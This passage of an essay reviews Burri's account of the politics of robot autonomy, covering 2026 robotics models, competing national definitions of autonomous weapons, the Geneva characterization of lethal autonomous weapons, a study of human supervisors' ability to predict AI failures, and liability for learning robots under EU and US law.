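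The 96% success rate is hard to interpret because DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, their duration or the speed of the line, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. One failure in 25 would also matter to a factory. Success rates on other tasks varied widely. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging mug and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model had scored zero on the toolbox and dustpan tasks.

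Burri's claim that success in one area does not easily carry over to another has aged badly, but his point that having a body makes things harder for a robot has held up well. A model that can do sums on an abacus still can't reliably wash dishes. Roboticists disagree about how long this limitation will last. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that Astra was "not very useful" for now, while Chong Zhang at ETH Zurich thought that one large model might eventually handle both reasoning and movement.

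Reading news about artificial intelligence as news about robots is therefore less of a mistake than it was in 2016. This strengthens the observers' view, since they often make that inference. It also makes the operators' view go out of date faster. An engineer's accurate description in September of what a language model could do with two robot arms would have been wrong by late November.

### What makes it politics

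"Politics" in Burri's title refers to how people choose a meaning of "autonomy" that suits their purposes, and how that choice affects what gets regulated. Officials who adopt the technical meaning will look at existing machines and write rules for testing them and training their operators, while those who adopt the philosophical meaning will ask which machines nobody should ever build. Both approaches appeared in the same week of November 2012, when Human Rights Watch published its case for a ban and the US Defense Department issued a directive on autonomy in its own weapon systems. Because diplomats and officials have limited time, whoever settles the meaning also decides part of what they discuss.

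It doesn't follow that anyone is insincere, or that a view is false because it is useful to the person who holds it. A person may join a campaign because the prospect of autonomous weapons already frightened them, and an engineer may talk modestly about robots after years of watching them fall over. In both cases the belief came before the interest. Kuka's table-tennis match was a deception, but Pratt and Human Rights Watch didn't have to deceive anyone to reach their different conclusions.

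Burri's explanation is weaker on how much each cause matters, because his examples, though well chosen, cannot show whether commercial interest matters more than anthropomorphism. A researcher could learn more by comparing what one company tells investors, customers and regulators about the same robot. If the meaning of "autonomous" changed with the audience, that would be good evidence for commercial interest as a cause.

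### Would degrees of autonomy settle it?

A rival approach is to grade a machine's autonomy instead of asking whether the machine is autonomous. The white paper that Burri co-wrote does this with its dimensions of operational autonomy, such as the operator's "control distance". Grading would show a difference between the robots of 2026 that is hidden when they are all called autonomous. Artificial Analysis's simulated humanoid gets a one-sentence order in a room it has not been in before. Apollo 2 works in a real factory, but its job is narrow and its surroundings are orderly.

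Kim, Anthis and Sebo, who wrote the 2024 review of research on human-robot interaction, went further and distinguished six forms: operational, intentional, shared, non-deterministic, cognitive and physical autonomy. The non-deterministic form concerns how much people decide before the robot starts. Curtis Karnow, a legal writer whom Burri cites, focused on this form and thought the robots worth a lawyer's attention are those whose methods their users cannot predict. A robot can run for a month without help and do exactly the same thing every day, while one that needs constant supervision can still surprise its operator.

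Such schemes mostly refine the operators' view, because people can measure only machines that exist. A delegate in Geneva could learn from them that a weapon scores high on mobility and low on learning, but not which scores a treaty should forbid or how the next generation of weapons will score. The six forms include intentional and cognitive autonomy, which go beyond what engineers usually mean by autonomy, but no one can tell from the list which forms future machines will have.

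Describing autonomy in degrees could still help the observers. The claim that "fully autonomous weapons are years away" is almost impossible to check. A forecast that by 2035 some army will have a weapon able to search a city for a week and choose its own targets could be proved wrong, and campaigners who made it would be easier to argue with.

### What autonomous machines depend on

Grading a robot's autonomy assumes that the robot has a certain amount of it to measure. Rommetveit and colleagues question this assumption and study how networks of industry and policy create robot autonomy. The California contest fits their approach, since DARPA created a demand for autonomy by offering a prize and degrading the radio link. Burri explains why people interpret robots differently, but says less about why the robots in the contest existed.

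Bächle (2023), in *The age of machine autonomy?*, calls the either-or understanding of autonomy "largely useless" and would rather ask how these machines change the way people relate to one another. *Autonomous systems and their attachments*, a call for papers from the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), proposes studying what the machines depend on, how the world might have to change to accommodate robots, and who will pay for the infrastructure. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, has similarly argued that the supposed independence of self-driving cars hides their ties to roads, rules and other people.

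Astra is an example of such a tie. The model is far too large to run on board a robot, so the robot depends on a distant data centre and an internet connection. Zeyu Shen of Princeton told Williams that robots would probably still need a small local model in case the connection failed. DARPA's teams also had to plan for connection failures in 2015.

The call for papers also says that technology billionaires like to discuss job losses and superintelligence "precisely because they sidestep the real politics of AI". Perhaps some do, but their motives are not a reason to dismiss those questions. The call also assumes that AI will be less independent than its proponents suggest, a forecast that could turn out to be wrong. Even a machine that depends on people and infrastructure can do harm. A weapon that needs a satellite link and a maintenance crew, for example, can still pick the wrong target.

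## What follows for weapons law and liability

*The Politics of Robot Autonomy* discusses weapons at length but liability mostly in the notes, where Burri calls predictability "a crucial element of legal responsibility". Most of the legal texts that test his distinction are newer than his article. They include a description of autonomous weapons that government experts in Geneva adopted in September 2026 and a European law on defective products that applies from 9 December 2026.

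### One munition, eight definitions

A loitering munition is an explosive drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Suppose an army launches one that carries a library of radar signals. It scans for two hours, and when it detects a match, it dives on the transmitter. The crew chooses the area and the library, but nobody approves the particular radar it hits.

In the United States, this weapon counts as autonomous under the January 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 because, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator." The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the definition depends on the operator's role, not on the technology's sophistication.

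The same weapon is not autonomous under the UK's former definition, which required a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", because the munition only matches signals. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, objected that no AI system had such abilities or was likely to gain them. Their prediction looks weaker now that language models can turn a one-sentence order into a robot's movements, though people still argue about whether this amounts to understanding.

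Taddeo and Blanchard collected twelve official definitions dating from 2012 to 2020. They did not discuss this munition, but applying some of the definitions to it shows how much governments disagreed.

| Source of the definition | Main requirements | Is the munition autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Selects and engages targets without further human intervention | Yes |
| Red Cross (ICRC), 2016 | Selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Yes |
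| Switzerland | Partly or fully replaces a person in the use of force, notably in targeting | Yes |
| Netherlands, 2017 | Selects targets by preset criteria, and nobody can stop the attack after launch | Only if the crew cannot call it off |
| Norway, 2017 | Finds and attacks targets alone, but not within very tight limits of place and time | Depends on the size of the area and whether two hours is long |
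| France, 2016 | A future weapon with no link to the chain of command, probably self-learning | No |
| China, 2018 | Lethal, uncontrolled, unstoppable, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond human expectations | No |
| United Kingdom, 2018 | Understands higher-level intent | No |

Adding an abort button would take the munition out of the Dutch definition without changing how it finds a target. A weapon that met all five conditions in China's definition would be militarily useless, or at least very unattractive. This helps explain how China could support a ban on using such weapons without restricting less autonomous ones. The campaign group Article 36 made a similar complaint about Britain, warning in a passage that Taddeo and Blanchard quote that its promise not to develop such weapons "could appear progressive without actually applying any constraint".

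This complicates Burri's picture of who benefits from which view. In his account, it is the campaigners who look ahead. But a government can also use a philosophical, future-oriented meaning of autonomy to condemn robots that don't yet exist while buying those on sale today. The UN's disarmament research institute had predicted that each side would seek a definition that served its aims and interests.

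Taddeo and Blanchard think that definitions that focus on futuristic weapons distract from the weapons armies have or will soon have. They propose a value-neutral definition based on autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control and purpose. The American wording suggests a simpler way to avoid the problem, which is to describe what a weapon does and leave open how it does it. That wording applies equally to an old radar-hunting drone and to weapons not yet invented.

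### Geneva agrees on a description

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that there was no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. On 4 September the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts adopted a definition, or at least a "characterization", by consensus. It describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its operator, and "in a way that results in loss of life".

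This is much closer to the American definition than to the old British one, since the weapon doesn't have to understand or learn anything. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), written before the final session, calls selecting a target without human intervention the "definitional core". The radar-hunting munition therefore qualifies if its targets have crews. If it attacks only unattended transmitters, whether it qualifies is less clear because of the phrase about loss of life. The June draft that the Lieber Institute quotes did not include that phrase.

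In another respect, the text became wider. The June draft referred to "functionally integrated" components. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this limited the definition to parts a weapon needs to work. A military weather station may help a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it. The new wording, "operating together", is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a second may confirm it and whichever launcher is nearest may fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. Sari thinks states might even have to carry out a legal weapons review of equipment that is not a weapon, simply because it could feed data to one. The group's chair said the new words meant the same as the old ones and avoided terms that delegations understood differently.

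The experts thus made the characterization somewhat clearer about the human being but somewhat less clear about where the machine ends. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, had called the draft characterization "workable and principled" in August and urged states not to weaken it. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the adopted report did not reflect all the progress made but was a good enough basis for starting treaty negotiations.

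The CCW's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without opening the treaty negotiations that Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four others had proposed. Countries agreed to keep talking and to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. They made no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported broad support halfway through the conference, but the 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States.

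Burri was right that a better definition would not end the dispute, but the events of 2026 suggest that the meaning of "autonomy" was never the main obstacle. States agreed on a description of autonomous weapons in September, but could not agree in November to negotiate rules for them because some states want to build them. States may have found the description easy to accept because no obligation depended on it yet. If they ever attach a prohibition to it, the argument about "operating together" will probably become much more heated.

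### Can a supervisor see the failure coming?

Burri later studied human control himself in "Who is controlling whom?" (2023), an opinion paper written with three colleagues on security work such as armed conflict, policing and disaster relief. The paper describes different ways to arrange control between people and AI. One reverses the usual demand for human control and has the AI control the human. A simple example would be a gunsight that blocked fire at an ambulance. It might prevent a crime, but it would also make it harder to say who was in charge, which people wanted human control to make clear.

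The second project was an experiment by a team of seven, including Burri, that tested whether people can tell when a machine is about to fail (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues 2023, *Human control redressed*). In Zurich, 119 students each played 30 rounds of a video game in which the player fires a spaceship's engines to land it between two flags. They then watched recordings of 20 attempts by a neural network and 20 by a human player. Each recording stopped between half and three quarters of the way through, and the student had to guess whether the landing would succeed. The researchers chose recordings in which the neural network and the human did equally well.

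Students who knew who was flying guessed correctly for 69.8% of the human's successful landings but 61.6% of the AI's. For failed landings, the figures were 65.9% and 54.2%. The gap was similar among students who did not know who was flying, so the label "AI" did not cause it. The AI's odd flying style is a likelier cause. It tended to come down outside the flags and slide into place, whereas people usually steadied the ship over the middle first.

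The students did not notice that they were worse at predicting the AI. Those who had landed the ship more often themselves were more confident in their guesses but no more accurate. Since 60% of the landings succeeded, a student who always answered "success" would have scored slightly better on the AI than the average student, who got about 59% right.

The students were beginners who got no feedback on their guesses and never had to intervene, so the experiment doesn't show that a trained drone operator cannot supervise a drone. But it does expose a weakness in rules that merely require a person to be able to override the machine, because an override button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. The result is also relevant to Burri's 2016 complaint that "meaningful human control" was as vague as autonomy, because researchers can measure predictability and compare it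 with a human benchmark.

### Why unpredictability matters to fault

Predictability matters outside weapons law too. In most legal systems, people who cause harm through carelessness have to pay for it, and whether they were careless depends partly on what they could have foreseen. If a robot injures someone in a way that nobody could have foreseen, there may be no one at fault.

Curtis Karnow reserves the word "autonomous" for robots that learn on their own. By that standard, a toaster causes no difficulty for the law because it always makes toast the same way. Markus Wagner made a similar point about weapons in a 2014 article, which Burri quotes in his notes, when he wrote that a fully autonomous system's course of action is "not necessarily completely predictable for the operator". Burri connects this unpredictability with the surprising behaviour of the thousand-robot swarm, and advises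 the producers of a naval drone swarm to take such behaviour into account.

That advice points to an answer to Karnow and Wagner. A producer who knows that a swarm can behave unexpectedly has foreseen an important risk, even without knowing what the swarm will do. Courts generally ask whether someone could foresee the kind of harm, not every step that led to it, so unpredictability defeats a claim of fault only when even the type of accident was not reasonably foreseeable. The owner of a dog that has already bitten three visitors cannot predict which visitor it will bite next, but a court won't accept this as an excuse.

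Human Rights Watch was more pessimistic in *Mind the Gap*, its April 2015 report on accountability for killer robots. It argued that nobody could punish the robot, which has no criminal intent, and that prosecutors would rarely be able to convict its commander, who may not have known what the robot would do. Civil claims would also be difficult because victims would have to prove a defect in a very complicated machine, and American law gives the military and its contractors considerable immunity.

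The report identifies a real gap, but it is narrower than the slogan suggests. A commander who sends a weapon into a crowded market knowing that it cannot recognise civilians has made a culpable decision before the weapon selects anyone. States also remain responsible under international law for what their armed forces do. Responsibility is harder to assign when a weapon passes its tests, is used in a suitable place and then kills the wrong people for reasons that nobody can reconstruct. Contractor immunity would also protect the maker of a badly designed rifle, so autonomy does not fully explain that part of the gap.

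Self-driving cars are more likely to shift liability risk than to remove it. Melinda Lohmann, whose article on self-driving vehicles appeared in the same special issue as Burri's, concluded that manufacturers would bear more of it. When nobody is driving, a crash can't be blamed on a driver's mistake, so the obvious thing to look for is a defect in the car.

### "Autonomy" in European law

Burri was unimpressed by the EU's early work on robots. The EU supported the research project Robolaw with hundreds of thousands of euros, but he describes its outcome in a note as "limited". The European Parliament drew on that kind of work in a resolution of 16 February 2017, which asked the European Commission to propose civil law rules for robotics.

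The European Parliament's resolution defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to make decisions and carry them out in the outside world, independently of external control or influence, and described this autonomy as purely technological. That matches the operators' view. But Parliament also asked the Commission to consider, in the long run, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" that would have to compensate for any damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter in 2018, and the Commission never proposed it.

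Critics could fairly say that Parliament slipped from a technical meaning of autonomy, based on sensors and software, to one that applies to persons. The slip is less serious than it looks because legal personality does not require a conscience; companies have it so that they can own property, sign contracts and pay their debts. The better, more practical objection is that an electronic person can pay damages only if someone gives it money or insurance, and lawmakers could require the same insurance from the robot's owner without creating a person.

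The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the word much more cautiously. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, among other things, operates with "varying levels of autonomy". This helps to distinguish AI from ordinary software, but the Act sets no level at which a system becomes autonomous in law. Its main obligations depend on how people use a system, such as to choose job applicants or run critical infrastructure, and it requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

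The Commission proposed a separate law on liability, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have helped victims prove fault, for instance by letting courts presume in some cases that a defendant's carelessness had caused the AI's harmful output. Member states and Parliament could not agree on it, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

The new Product Liability Directive remains, and it covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a directive from 1985 and makes producers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. Software now counts as a product. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour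 causes. This makes unpredictability, which could be an excuse under fault-based law, closer to a reason for holding the manufacturer liable.

### A delivery robot on the pavement

Suppose a courier company buys a small delivery robot in 2027. The robot learns from its deliveries that it saves time by cutting close to shop doorways. A woman then steps out of a bakery, trips over it and breaks her wrist.

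She could sue the courier company for carelessness. If its staff had ignored reports of near misses at the bakery, she would have a strong case. If the robot had changed its route only that morning, the company could reply that it had no warning. She might answer that robots on pavements can obviously run into people on any route. National traffic law might also make the company strictly liable, depending on how the country classifies such robots.

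To succeed against the manufacturer, she would have to show that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this defect caused her injury. She would not have to show that anyone was careless. The manufacturer could not easily defend itself by arguing that the robot was safe when it left the factory and learned the unsafe behaviour later, because the directive limits that defence where the manufacturer still controls the software. If the technical evidence were too complicated for her to prove the defect, a court could order disclosure and, under certain conditions, presume that the robot was defective.

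As with the vacuum cleaner, the court can decide the case without defining autonomy. It has to determine who knew about the doorways, who controlled the software and how safe a pavement robot ought to be. A remote supervisor's approval of the route would matter a good deal as evidence of carelessness, not because it made the robot less autonomous.

### A company with nobody in it

The American law professor Shawn Bayern found another way to give such a robot some legal standing without new law. A person sets up a limited liability company under US law, with an operating agreement that binds the company to do whatever the software determines. The founder then withdraws, leaving the company with no members. The software now effectively controls a legal person, though it isn't one itself. The company can own the delivery robot, hire a repairer and be sued by the woman with the broken wrist.

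Lawyers can dispute whether a company may survive without members, and the answer varies with the statute. In 2017 Bayern, Burri and four co-authors compared the possibilities in American, German, Swiss and British law in "Company Law and Autonomous Systems". They described the paper as not normative, meaning that it examined what company law allows without recommending it. This neutrality resembles Burri's refusal to rank the two views of autonomy and is just as hard to maintain. The subtitle calls the paper a blueprint for lawyers, entrepreneurs and regulators, and an entrepreneur could use a blueprint to keep assets away from injured pedestrians.

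Bayern's route also shows that legal personality has little to do with autonomy in either sense, because the software in charge could be a language model or a spreadsheet. The woman would mainly worry about whether the company had any money.

### Is autonomy one legal issue?

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, argued in "Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Autonomy" (2020) that the word "autonomy" covers three regulatory problems. The first is the practical difficulty of managing the risks of new technology. The second is whether it is moral to let machines perform certain functions at all. The third is whether public authorities can legitimately hand their decisions to algorithms.

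The legal problem with the delivery robot is almost entirely one of injury and compensation. If it injured fewer people than bicycle couriers do, and victims could get compensation, most of the problem would be gone. A welfare office that lets software refuse benefits has a problem of legitimacy even if the software makes fewer mistakes than its clerks, because citizens are entitled to a decision from someone who can answer for it.

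The loitering munition is harder to classify. Better sensors and stricter testing would meet the objection that it may hit the wrong radar, but not the objection that no machine should decide whom to kill, which applies even to a perfectly accurate munition. Taddeo and Blanchard note that the appeal to human dignity does not depend on how sophisticated the technology is. Delegates in Geneva hold both objections, sometimes at once, and the description they adopted in September fits either.
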